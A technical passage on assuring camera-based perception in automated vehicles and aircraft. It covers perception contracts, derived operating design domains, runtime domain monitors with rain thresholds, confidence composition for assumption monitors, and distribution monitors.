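Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step it corrects half of the offset that perception reports, and wind pushes it by up to 0.3 metres. If the true offset is $s$ and perception reports $y$, the next offset is $s - y/2 + w$, where $w$ is the push. The car stays within 1 metre as long as

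$$|y - s| \le 1.4 - |s|$$

This inequality defines a correct contract. At the centre of the lane, perception may be wrong by 1.4 metres, but at the edge it may be wrong by only 0.4 metres. If tests show errors of up to 0.3 metres under cloud and 0.6 metres in low sun, perception conforms under cloud but not near the edge of the lane in low sun, so low sun has to stay out of $E$.

One map therefore serves as both perception's guarantee and the planner's assumption. If the ODD lies inside $E$, the implicit coverage contract becomes explicit.

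### Building a contract for a landing

In 2023, researchers used the DaRePC algorithm to build perception contracts for a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres out at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3°. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or abandon the landing.

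The researchers varied two conditions. Ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun to the runway ranged from about −6° to 34°. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the full range of conditions, a set of starting positions, and one nominal condition in which the aircraft can land safely.
2. Sample states and conditions at random, render an image for each, and record perception's estimate.
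3. Fit $M$ to the samples. One regression gives the centre of $M(s)$, and a second gives a radius wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
4. Compute every position the aircraft could reach if perception returned any estimate in $M(s)$.
5. If all these positions are inside the boxes, stop, because the contract is correct. If at some moment none of them are, report a counterexample. Otherwise, split the starting positions into smaller groups, remove conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to step 2.

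The share in step 3 is less than 100 per cent, so the researchers also needed to know how far the true share might fall below the one they measured. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples required:

$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true shortfall is larger. For a shortfall of 1 percentage point and a risk of 0.1 per cent, $n$ is about 34,500, and the researchers used 40,000.

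They also applied the algorithm to a drone flying through a sequence of gates in a simulation of their laboratory. The drone's perception was more sensitive to the conditions, so they set a lower target.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
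| Runs inside $E$ that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Conformance during those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs outside $E$ that violated the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last row suggests that the algorithm mostly removed dangerous conditions. Two of the ten landings outside $E$ were safe, as expected, because the algorithm also removes conditions it cannot prove safe.

The shape of $E$ for the landing would be hard to guess. Perception was generally poor when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. But it also failed in nearly normal light, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun was at roughly 14° to 23°, because glare hid the key points. At the same sun angles it worked in dim light, between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing light. An ODD that lists a separate range for each attribute cannot express this, so it would have to either permit the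 glare or prohibit the dim conditions in which perception works.

The derived conditions are also safe only in combination with a narrow range of starting positions. These figures are for starting heights between 118 and 122 metres. When the researchers widened that range to 100–140 metres and tripled the range of starting distances, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract. All 30 simulations from the states and conditions it identified left the boxes.

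### Starting from the controller's stability

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the boxes with a stability requirement, under which the aircraft must converge on its intended path. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, $V(s)$, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If $V$ keeps falling whenever the aircraft is outside a target region, the aircraft must end up in that region.

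With perfect perception, an engineer only has to check that $V$ falls for the one correct report in each state. A Lyapunov perception contract requires it to fall for every report the contract allows:

$$\dot V(s, y) < 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ outside the target and every } y \in M(s)$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate of change of $V$. The conformance condition is the same as before. Engineers usually design a controller as if perception were perfect, and the Lyapunov function from that design can serve as the first candidate for $V$.

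For the landing, $V$ is half the squared distance from the intended path plus terms for errors in orientation. The target is $V \le 6.48$, which keeps the aircraft within 3.6 metres of the path, since $3.6^2/2 = 6.48$. The algorithm fits a contract to samples as DaRePC does, then divides the states into a fine grid and computes an upper bound on $\dot V$ in each cell. If the bound is zero or more in any cell outside the target, the algorithm shrinks the set of conditions around the nominal one, fits a new contract and checks again.

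Li, Ji and colleagues ran the algorithm on two sets of images. The first was from a simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as in 2023. The second was from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light from 0.6 to 1 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4. In both cases, the algorithm found a contract and what they call the ODD, a set of conditions in which they show the landing system to be stable. The ODD is again an irregular shape rather than a simple range for each condition.

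The analysis thus produces the ODD, as in the method of Christensen and colleagues, but here a condition stays in the ODD only if perception's errors in it are small enough for the controller to tolerate. In the earlier notation, this is a direct attempt to place $O$ inside $F$.

A derived ODD still has to be turned into something an operator can use. A light level of 0.6 is a setting in rendering software, and a pilot has no instrument that shows it. Someone would have to relate these settings to measurable light and snow, which could introduce new errors. The ODD may also be too narrow for the intended service, in which case the team has to improve perception or choose a controller that tolerates larger errors.

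### Reasoning backwards from a report

A vehicle in operation does not know its true state, so it cannot look up $M(s)$. It does know what perception has just reported. The inverse of a contract gives every true state that could have produced the report:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{\, s : y \in M(s) \,\}$$

A simpler contract for the lane example limits the error to at most 0.4 metres everywhere. If perception estimates that the car is 0.5 metres right of centre, the true offset is between 0.1 and 0.9 metres right. A cautious controller would steer as if the offset were 0.9 metres.

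Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, test this strategy on simulated cruise control, where a car must keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With standard neural networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, only the nine in clear weather were safe. When the car acted on the riskiest state that fitted each report, it safely completed 33 of the other 45 (73 per cent). The correction lengthened these journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent. Miao had already reported the 73 per cent figure in a master's thesis, *Safe autonomy* (2024).

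Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to a lack of conformance. They learned the inverse from about 5,000 recorded pairs of states and reports, and on test data it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. However, although all three controllers used the same perception, the strategy made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. The controllers may have taken the car into different states, some of which the learned inverse covered badly. If so, a team would need to check conformance again whenever it changed the controller.

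### Calculating the detection rates perception must reach

A perception contract bounds a measurement, such as a position, but for a detector the planner needs a rate. Incer and colleagues calculate this rate with Pacti, a software tool for assume-guarantee contracts, using an operation called the quotient. Given a contract for the whole system and one for an existing component, the quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing component that lets the two components together satisfy the system's contract.

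Their example is a car that should stop at a crossing only if it detects a pedestrian. Perception sorts what is on the crossing into three classes (a pedestrian, another object, or nothing), and the car has a controller for each. The true-positive rate, $TP$, is the share of cases in a class that perception classifies correctly. For distances $d$ from 1 to 10 units, the system's contract requires the car to meet its safety property for pedestrians with probability

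$$P \ge 0.99\,(1 - 0.1d)$$

The pedestrian controller's contract assumes that $TP$ is at least 0.6, and guarantees

$$P \ge 1.58\,TP - 0.622$$

The controller's guarantee is enough if $1.58\,TP - 0.622 \ge 0.99 - 0.099d$. Solving for $TP$ gives perception's requirement:

$$TP \ge 1.02 - 0.063d \quad \text{and} \quad TP \ge 0.6$$

| Distance | Probability the system must achieve | True-positive rate for pedestrians |
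|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 49.5% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

For the other two classes, the system's requirements are so easy to meet that only the controllers' own minimums matter. These are 30 per cent for objects and 60 per cent for an empty crossing.

These rates determine the planner's tolerance $\tau(c)$. At distance 1, perception may miss or misclassify at most 4.3 per cent of pedestrians. Even with perfect perception, the guarantee for this controller would be only $1.58 - 0.622 = 95.8$ per cent. If a customer wanted 99 per cent at every distance, no improvement in perception would make the proof work, and the team would need a different controller.

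The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody would accept a car that has to behave safely only half the time towards a pedestrian at distance 5. The contract's assumptions cover distance but not light or weather, so a team would have to check the rate separately in every condition the ODD permits and recalculate the requirement for wet roads.

To find out how detection rates affect safety, Incer and colleagues model the drive as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. They take these probabilities from the detector's overall error rates. The model therefore treats detections at different time steps as independent and ignores errors that persist from frame to frame.

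### Conformance checked on samples

Li, Ji and colleagues define a contract as requiring conformance in every state and condition, and their stability proof relies on this. But they check conformance on samples, and their algorithm's target for the share that conform is below 100 per cent. The 2023 landing study has the same gap. Its 30 test landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 410 fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof does not apply to a landing with even one such estimate. All 30 landings still stayed in the required boxes, and only one left the range of positions the algorithm had computed. These simulation results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the theorem would provide if it applied.

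The statistical claim also needs a small correction. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn. Both algorithms fit the contract to the samples and then measure conformance on the same samples, so the true confidence is lower than stated. The difference is probably small with 40,000 samples and a simple contract, and measuring conformance on fresh samples would remove it.

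A more serious problem is that conformance is an average over the distribution the samples came from. In the landing study, 7.6 per cent of the samples did not conform. A patch of conditions that made up 5 per cent of the samples could have failed completely without bringing overall conformance below the target. The researchers did map conformance for each patch of light and sun angle, which is easy to inspect with only two conditions.

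The formula for $n$ does not depend on the number of conditions, so 34,500 samples are enough to establish average conformance whether a team varies two conditions or ten. Establishing the same level of conformance separately in every patch takes 34,500 samples per patch. With ten intervals per condition, that is 3.45 million samples for two conditions and 345 trillion for ten. The contract therefore has the same coverage problem as the ODD, except that the team is now checking whether perception's errors stay within a known limit.

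In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) criticise safety guarantees for vision systems for depending on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution. They instead use models in which probabilities can be ranges, and add a validation step that measures how far the guarantees apply to the real world. This makes the dependence on data visible, but the approach still needs data from the conditions in question.

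### Scenes that do not fit in a few numbers

All these contracts need a short list of numbers for the true state and another for the environment. In the landing studies, six numbers describe the aircraft, and each set of images varies only two environmental conditions. Li, Ji and colleagues limit their method to environments with a finite number of parameters. In their simulator, the state and conditions fully determine the estimate, but on a real runway the estimate also depends on details missing from these lists, such as tyre marks.

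*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of guarantees partly to the high dimension of camera images and the sensitivity of neural networks to slight changes in the surroundings. Simulators avoid part of the problem by providing exact true states and repeatable weather. For real recordings, someone has to measure the true state separately, for example with a precise positioning system, and find enough recordings of each condition.

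A street scene is harder still, because the number of road users varies and a fixed list of numbers can't describe its state. Perception may also miss an object entirely rather than misjudge its position. If the shuttle's contract allowed perception to miss the woman on the crossing, it would be correct only if the shuttle were safe without detecting her; otherwise, a single miss would break the contract. Such contracts are therefore most practical for landing, lane keeping and following one vehicle, where the system estimates only a few quantities. For pedestrians, it is more realistic to limit how often or for how long perception misses them.

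### Perception assumptions in published guarantees

Even researchers who prove guarantees seldom write such limits down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more subject labels, 637 in total. About 54 per cent of the labels concerned how the system was modelled, and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing or perception.

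Safety was the most common guarantee, making up 27 per cent of guarantee labels. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a workable plan exists). Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. The survey also found that many safety guarantees hold only for particular starting states, as the landing contract does.

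The 8.5 per cent figure should be read with some caution. The survey covers control and verification in general, so some of its papers may describe systems with no camera, and others include the perception assumption in a larger model under a different label. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin also chose papers with clear guarantees, so the corpus is unrepresentative of engineering practice. Companies that do not attempt a proof have less reason to state their assumptions.

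One example in the survey would suit the shuttle: a paper by Yang proves safety if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. For pedestrians, the condition could be that perception misses a person in at most two of any five consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, detection would be delayed by at most 0.2 seconds, in which time the shuttle travels 1.4 metres at 25 km/h. The planner can add 1.4 metres to its stopping distance, but it could not derive such a margin from an average miss rate. The team would still have to show that the limit holds at dusk, in rain and for people in dark coats.

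## Checking in operation that conditions are inside the domain

Tests and contracts for perception apply only under stated conditions, so a vehicle has to check as it drives that those conditions still hold. Software called a domain monitor does this by comparing current conditions with the ODD specification. Careful route planning makes a vehicle less likely to leave its ODD, but *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks driving between depots as its example, considers some exits inevitable in an open environment.

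### From the written ODD to a verdict

The monitor needs an ODD that software can evaluate. Engineers can write one in ASAM's OpenODD format or in a configuration language, as in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025). Each entry states a condition on an attribute, such as "rain is at most 5 mm an hour", and the monitor needs a source of data for each attribute. The invented shuttle could get its position from satellites, the road type from a map, and its speed from its wheels. Rain could come from a windscreen sensor and a weather service, and visibility from cameras and lidar.

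Suppose the shuttle is on its route at 17:20 on a November evening, travelling at 22 km/h in 2.1 mm of rain an hour, with visibility of 400 metres and the street lighting on. Every statement is true, so the monitor sends the planner the verdict "inside". At 17:31 the measured rain reaches 5.6 mm an hour. This makes the statement about rain false, and one false statement is enough to change the verdict to "outside".

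If the rain sensor stops reporting, the monitor cannot tell whether the rain condition is met, so it needs a third verdict, "unknown". Treating "unknown" as "outside" is the cautious choice, but a broken rain sensor could then stop the shuttle on a dry day.

Shakeri expresses this check in the set notation he uses for the ODD. Let $c(t, x, y)$ be the measured values of all the attributes at time $t$ and position $(x, y)$, and let $c_{\text{now}}$ be the values at the vehicle's present time and position. If $O$ is the ODD and $\text{Spec}$ its specification, then

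$$c_{\text{now}} \in O \iff \text{Spec}(c_{\text{now}}) = \text{true}$$

Because conditions depend on time and place, a monitor can also evaluate the specification for a point further along the route, where a map shows road works.

Shakeri builds $c$ from sensor measurements, so the formula can be true even when a faulty sensor measures the conditions incorrectly. He leaves measurement error to later research, along with more basic questions, such as whether to represent an object on the road as a point or give it a radius.

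In the safety argument for the trucks, correct measurement is a separate claim from the comparison with the permitted conditions. If a sensor reports 4 mm of rain when 6 mm is falling, and the limit is between the two, a correct comparison will still wrongly place the truck inside its domain.

### What a vehicle can observe

The attributes in the shuttle's ODD differ greatly in how well a vehicle can observe them.

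| Observability | Examples | Source | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured directly | Position, speed, mobile link | Satellite receiver, wheel sensors, modem | Tall buildings reflect satellite signals |
| Inferred | Rain, visibility, street lighting | Windscreen sensor, lidar, cameras | The value is an estimate from a model that may be wrong |
| Not observable in time | Ice on the next bend, fog behind a hill | Wheel slip, a sudden loss of visibility | The shuttle is already outside its ODD when the evidence arrives |

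Rain belongs in the middle row because a typical windscreen sensor estimates it indirectly, by shining infrared light into the glass and measuring how much of it the drops deflect. Dirt on the glass can distort the estimate.

The shuttle could use a measurable substitute for ice, such as an air temperature below 3 °C. This would catch most icy roads, but it would also stop the shuttle on cold, dry days. Combining several weak signals may be better. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of software models that track physical systems in operation, suggests accumulating evidence from indirect sources while accounting for the uncertainty of each. The shuttle's sources could be temperature, recent rain and reports of wheel slip from other vehicles.

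Engineers can look for unobservable attributes while they are still choosing sensors. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a 2025 German specification for railway ODDs, lists ten purposes of an ODD, one of which is to help developers work out which sensors or data they need to detect the ODD's limits (described in Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*).

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also mention a system that finds welding defects in photographs. Its ODD limits the image's brightness, the workpiece's rotation (30° either way) and its displacement (5 mm). Software can calculate brightness directly from the pixels, but it has to find the workpiece in the photograph before it can measure rotation from it. Checking even this small ODD therefore requires some perception.

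### A rain limit of 5 mm an hour

A limit on rain doesn't specify the period over which to measure it. A gauge that registers each 0.2 mm of water gives one reading every 2.4 minutes when rain falls at 5 mm an hour. An optical sensor responds faster, but its readings fluctuate unless software averages them. If rain reaches 8 mm an hour for twenty seconds but is otherwise light, the averaging period may determine whether the shuttle is inside its ODD. Shakeri's formula evaluates conditions at a single moment, and he leaves conditions that last for an interval to future work.

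Suppose the shuttle's sensor averages over a period that delays its readings by one minute, and its error is at most 0.5 mm an hour. The rain can increase by at most 0.5 mm an hour each minute, and the shuttle needs one minute to reach a safe place to stop. (All these figures are invented.) If $L$ is the limit, $e$ the largest error, $r$ the fastest increase, $T_d$ the delay and $T_s$ the time needed to stop, the monitor should report an exit when the reading passes

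$$\theta_{\text{exit}} = L - e - r\,(T_d + T_s) = 5 - 0.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = 3.5$$

In the worst case, a reading of 3.5 means the rain was really 4.0 a minute ago, is 4.5 now, and will be 5.0 when the shuttle stops.

A single threshold makes the verdict flicker. In steady rain of 3.5 mm an hour, readings vary between 3.0 and 4.0, and the verdict changes each time they cross 3.5, so the shuttle would repeatedly stop and set off again. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for re-entry. Readings in steady rain can differ by up to 1.0, twice the largest error, so re-entry at 2.5 is low enough that sensor error alone can't switch the verdict back and forth.

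Suppose the shuttle is scheduled to run 4,000 hours a year. Rain is above 5 mm an hour for 14 of those hours, between 3.5 and 5 for 26, and between 2.5 and 3.5 for 36. Half of those 36 hours come after a heavier spell, when the shuttle is waiting to restart. Ignoring sensor error, the lost service time is as follows.

| Rule | Hours stopped | Share of service |
|---|---|---|
| Stop above 5, with perfect knowledge of the rain | 14 | 0.35% |
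| Stop above 3.5 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Stop above 3.5, restart below 2.5 | 58 | 1.45% |

The shuttle therefore spends 44 hours a year standing still in rain that its ODD permits. A more accurate sensor would reduce this time, because the sensor's error affects both the margin and the gap between the thresholds. If the error fell to 0.1, the shuttle could stop at 3.9 and restart at 3.7. Removing the delay would raise the thresholds only to 4.0 and 3.0.

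The margin is also set as if every shower grew as fast as the worst one. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting the ODD's attributes instead. A probabilistic model estimates the chance that conditions will be outside the ODD $k$ periods ahead. The system issues a standard warning if the chance exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one. With thresholds of, say, 5 and 20 per cent, a 12 per cent chance of heavy rain in ten minutes would produce a standard warning. Light rain that is unlikely to get heavier would no longer stop the shuttle, but the shuttle's safety would then depend on an accurate forecast.

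### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

A driver who is watching the road can notice when an assistance system has reached its limits. An automated driving system cannot rely on this, because the driver may disengage. The EU driver-assistance rules on EUR-Lex allow disengagement only with such a system, because by definition it can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further input. The system itself must therefore detect when the ODD ends. ISO 34503, as Shakeri quotes it, calls monitoring "essential" for deciding when to stop safely or ask a human to take over.

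A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They include a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation for vehicle approvals. The UN received the text of the UN Regulation on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months from notification to object before it counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026).

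These rules give a developer little help with the margin for rain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, notes that a system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its driving. But the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must instead run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. The error, delay and thresholds of a rain monitor would belong in that safety case.

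The safety case also has to deal with attributes that depend on each other. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a research group at the University of Warwick, recommends wording that covers dependencies between attributes and between their values. For example, an ODD might permit 5 mm of rain at 15 km/h but only 2 mm at 25 km/h. A monitor that checked rain and speed separately would wrongly accept 5 mm at 25 km/h.

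*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. In the United States, the global technical regulation would take effect only if US regulators wrote it into national rules.

### When perception supplies its own evidence

Shakeri's sample ODD permits driving only where no pedestrians are present. A monitor can check this condition only by using perception's pedestrian detections. If perception misses 10 per cent of the people who walk onto the motorway, the monitor reports an exit for the other 90 per cent, but those pedestrians are already on the planner's object list. When perception misses someone, that person is absent from the list and the monitor wrongly reports that the car is inside its ODD.

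The evidence is circular because the same mistake causes the failure and hides it. A visibility estimate has a similar problem if a neural network produces it from the same camera images that the pedestrian detector uses. A film of water on the lens could make the detector miss people and also make the estimate wrong.

An independent sensor reduces the problem. If the main system misses 10 per cent of pedestrians, a thermal camera misses 20 per cent, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person in only 2 per cent of cases. If they tend to fail together, for example because heavy rain affects both, this can rise to 10 per cent. Sensors from different manufacturers are therefore not necessarily independent.

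Some attributes of the domain can be checked without perception. The time and the vehicle's position give the height of the sun, and a map gives the road type. A weather service is independent of the vehicle's cameras, although it can miss a local shower. Adding sources also adds false alarms. If each of two independent sources wrongly reports 2 per cent of the time that the vehicle has left the domain, and either can stop the vehicle, false alarms occur almost 4 per cent of the time.

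A second neural network used to recognise the limits of the ODD would need its own training and assurance, and ultimately its own ODD. Christensen and colleagues excluded learned detectors from their comparison of methods for this reason.

### Adding an alarm to the contract

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, study the same difficulty in ordinary software. Engineers can verify before deployment that a component keeps its guarantee $G$ when its assumption $A$ holds. They cannot verify $A$ itself, because it concerns an environment that they do not yet know. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add a monitor, which changes the contract to

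$$(A \Rightarrow G) \wedge (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$$

Sokolsky and colleagues use the example of a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS points. The program assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude between −90 and 90, and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that the times never decrease. It reads its input through a standard library, and the monitor receives only what the library passes on. They compare two versions of the program, one that reads number by number and one that reads line by line.

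| Change to the input | Reading number by number | Reading line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds an altitude to each line | The program mistakes the altitude for a time, and the monitor very probably raises a stream of alarms | The program ignores the altitude and gives the right answer |
| The line breaks disappear | The program gives the right answer | The program reads only the first point and gives a wrong answer without an alarm |

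Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues confirmed that neither monitor raises an alarm when the input satisfies the assumption. This check rules out false alarms but not missed violations, as the silent error in the last cell shows. One remedy is a richer input format, such as one that ends with the number of points sent, so that the monitor can detect when some are missing. Another is to place the monitor inside the library, where it has access to the original input.

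In a vehicle, perception takes the place of the library. A monitor that reads only the object list cannot detect what perception left out, but an independent sensor gives the monitor an unfiltered view of the road. The analogy is limited because the GPS format is a short list of exact rules, and nobody can write an equally exact description of every acceptable street.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

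Sokolsky's monitor gives a yes or a no, but evidence about visibility or ice is rarely that clear. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use probabilities instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe if a stated combination of assumptions holds.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on recorded data. When a well-calibrated monitor reports 0.9, the assumption holds in about 90 per cent of cases.
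3. Combine the estimates into one confidence that the proof applies.

Suppose safety requires enough light and enough visibility, and each assumption holds with probability 0.9. If they are independent, both hold with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Without independence, the probability is at least 0.8, because each assumption fails 10 per cent of the time, so one or both fail at most 20 per cent of the time. It is at most 0.9, which happens when both always fail together.

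The probability that all assumptions hold falls quickly as their number grows. The shuttle's ODD has eleven entries. If each holds with probability 0.9, the probability that all hold is 0.31 if they are independent, but could be as low as zero if they are not. At 0.99 each, it is 0.895 with independence and at least 0.89 without, so dependence matters much less when the individual monitors are good.

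Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes the independence estimate more conservative. If fog ruins both light and visibility, the failures overlap, and the true probability that both assumptions hold is above 0.81. The warning does apply to redundant sensors, such as the added thermal camera, where only one has to work.

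They also prove a lower bound for when the monitors are imperfect. If the product of two monitors' outputs is $x$, and the monitors' calibration errors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, then under some independence conditions

$$\Pr(A_1 \wedge A_2) \ge (x - e_1)(x - e_2)$$

for $x$ larger than both errors. With $x = 0.81$ and errors of 0.05, the guaranteed probability is only 0.58. Even with no error it is 0.66, because the proof uses only the fact that neither monitor's output can be lower than the product.

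Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. The first is an underpowered car that has to build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One monitor checks whether the starting position and sensor noise are in the range the proof covers, and the other checks whether the car moves as the model predicts. The second is an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline it inspects. One monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are in the proven range, and the other checks its movement against the model. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin jams and limits how sharply the vehicle can turn.

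The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18 per cent of the time and the underwater vehicle 6 per cent, so a violated assumption was a strong sign of danger.

The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety. Ranking is the probability that a safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the observed rate of safety.

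| Confidence used | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Underwater: ranking | Underwater: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Movement monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

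Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone. The product did well even though, unlike logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate, it needs no data on how the monitors behave together. The weighted average is a poor choice in principle because it can overstate the probability that both assumptions hold. If one assumption is certain and the other has a probability of 0.2, equal weights give 0.6 instead of 0.2.

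None of the combinations is accurate enough to decide alone whether a vehicle may carry passengers. In its worst confidence band, the product of the monitors' confidences overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both the underwater vehicle and the car. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but raised the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the overestimate hardly changed, because the movement monitor became less conservative at confidences of 90 per cent and above. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

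### Inside the ODD but beyond what perception can do

Ruchkin's monitors can predict safety because a proof shows that the assumptions they monitor are sufficient for it. A monitor that overestimates the probability of the assumptions therefore overestimates the probability of safety by no more than the same amount. An ordinary ODD has no such proof. The domain monitor checks that current conditions lie in $O$, the ODD, but not that $O$ lies within $F$, the conditions in which perception is good enough for the planner.

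The shuttle's ODD has no entry for low sun. In the earlier case of wet roads and low sun, where perception misses 40 per cent of pedestrians, a monitor with perfect sensors would therefore correctly report "inside" throughout the trip.

The error here is in the ODD, so better weather sensors would not help. Dario and colleagues note that the boundaries of a system-level ODD do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a machine-learning component. The mismatch can also make a monitor too strict. If perception works well in 7 mm of rain, a shuttle that stops at 5 mm runs less often without being safer.

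The domain monitor is often a good place to deal with a known weakness. For example, the team could add a statement that excludes wet roads when the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel. The shuttle can calculate the sun's position from its clock, location and heading, without using the dazzled cameras. But the team can only write such statements for weaknesses it knows about. To catch others, a monitor has to examine the images or the model's behaviour.

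## Checking inputs against the training data and the model's own behaviour

A domain monitor checks only the conditions that the ODD lists. If a camera slips out of focus on a dry, bright afternoon, every ODD condition still holds, although the training data may contain no blurred images. A detector can also miss a pedestrian in a sharp image much like those in its training data. Two other kinds of monitor deal with these cases. A distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, and a model-scope monitor checks the model's internal states or outputs for signs of error.

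*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for a European car. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn the sign. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers tuned training for the best overall score. The review counts all three cases as out-of-distribution.

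Dario and colleagues use the term more narrowly. In their scheme, a distribution monitor may examine only the input. Many published "out-of-distribution detectors" examine the model's internal features, so they count as model-scope monitors. When one of these raises an alarm, an engineer cannot tell whether the input was unusual or the model processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

Inputs can become unusual in two ways. In a covariate shift, images look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night. In a semantic shift, the content changes, as when a new kind of road sign appears. Hodge and colleagues point out that a vehicle may need to handle a blurred sign differently from a kind it has never encountered, so an alarm that doesn't distinguish the two may not be enough.

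### Limits on how an image looks

The distribution monitor in the runway study measures four properties of an image: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It works as follows:

1. Measure the four properties in every training image.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a fixed range, to the values of each property.
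3. Choose a small quantile, such as 1 per cent, and set limits that exclude the most extreme values.
4. In operation, measure the same properties in each new image, and reject the image if any of them is outside its limits.

This monitor raises some alarms even on images like the training images. If the limits cut off 1 per cent at each end, it rejects 2 per cent of such images on each property, and may reject up to 8 per cent in total across the four.

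It can also miss unusual images. Because it checks one property at a time, it accepts an image whose brightness and saturation are each normal, even if that combination never occurs in the training data. A truck on the runway would hardly change any of the four values. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a richer description of driving scenes. It encodes each image with a large general-purpose vision model and estimates how common such encodings are in the training data, to try to detect changes in both appearance and content.

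### Boxes around correct detections

The model-scope monitor in the runway study uses the list of numbers that the detector computes for each detection in its last layer before the output.

1. Run the detector on the training images and collect the list for each detection.
2. Keep only the lists that belong to correct detections.
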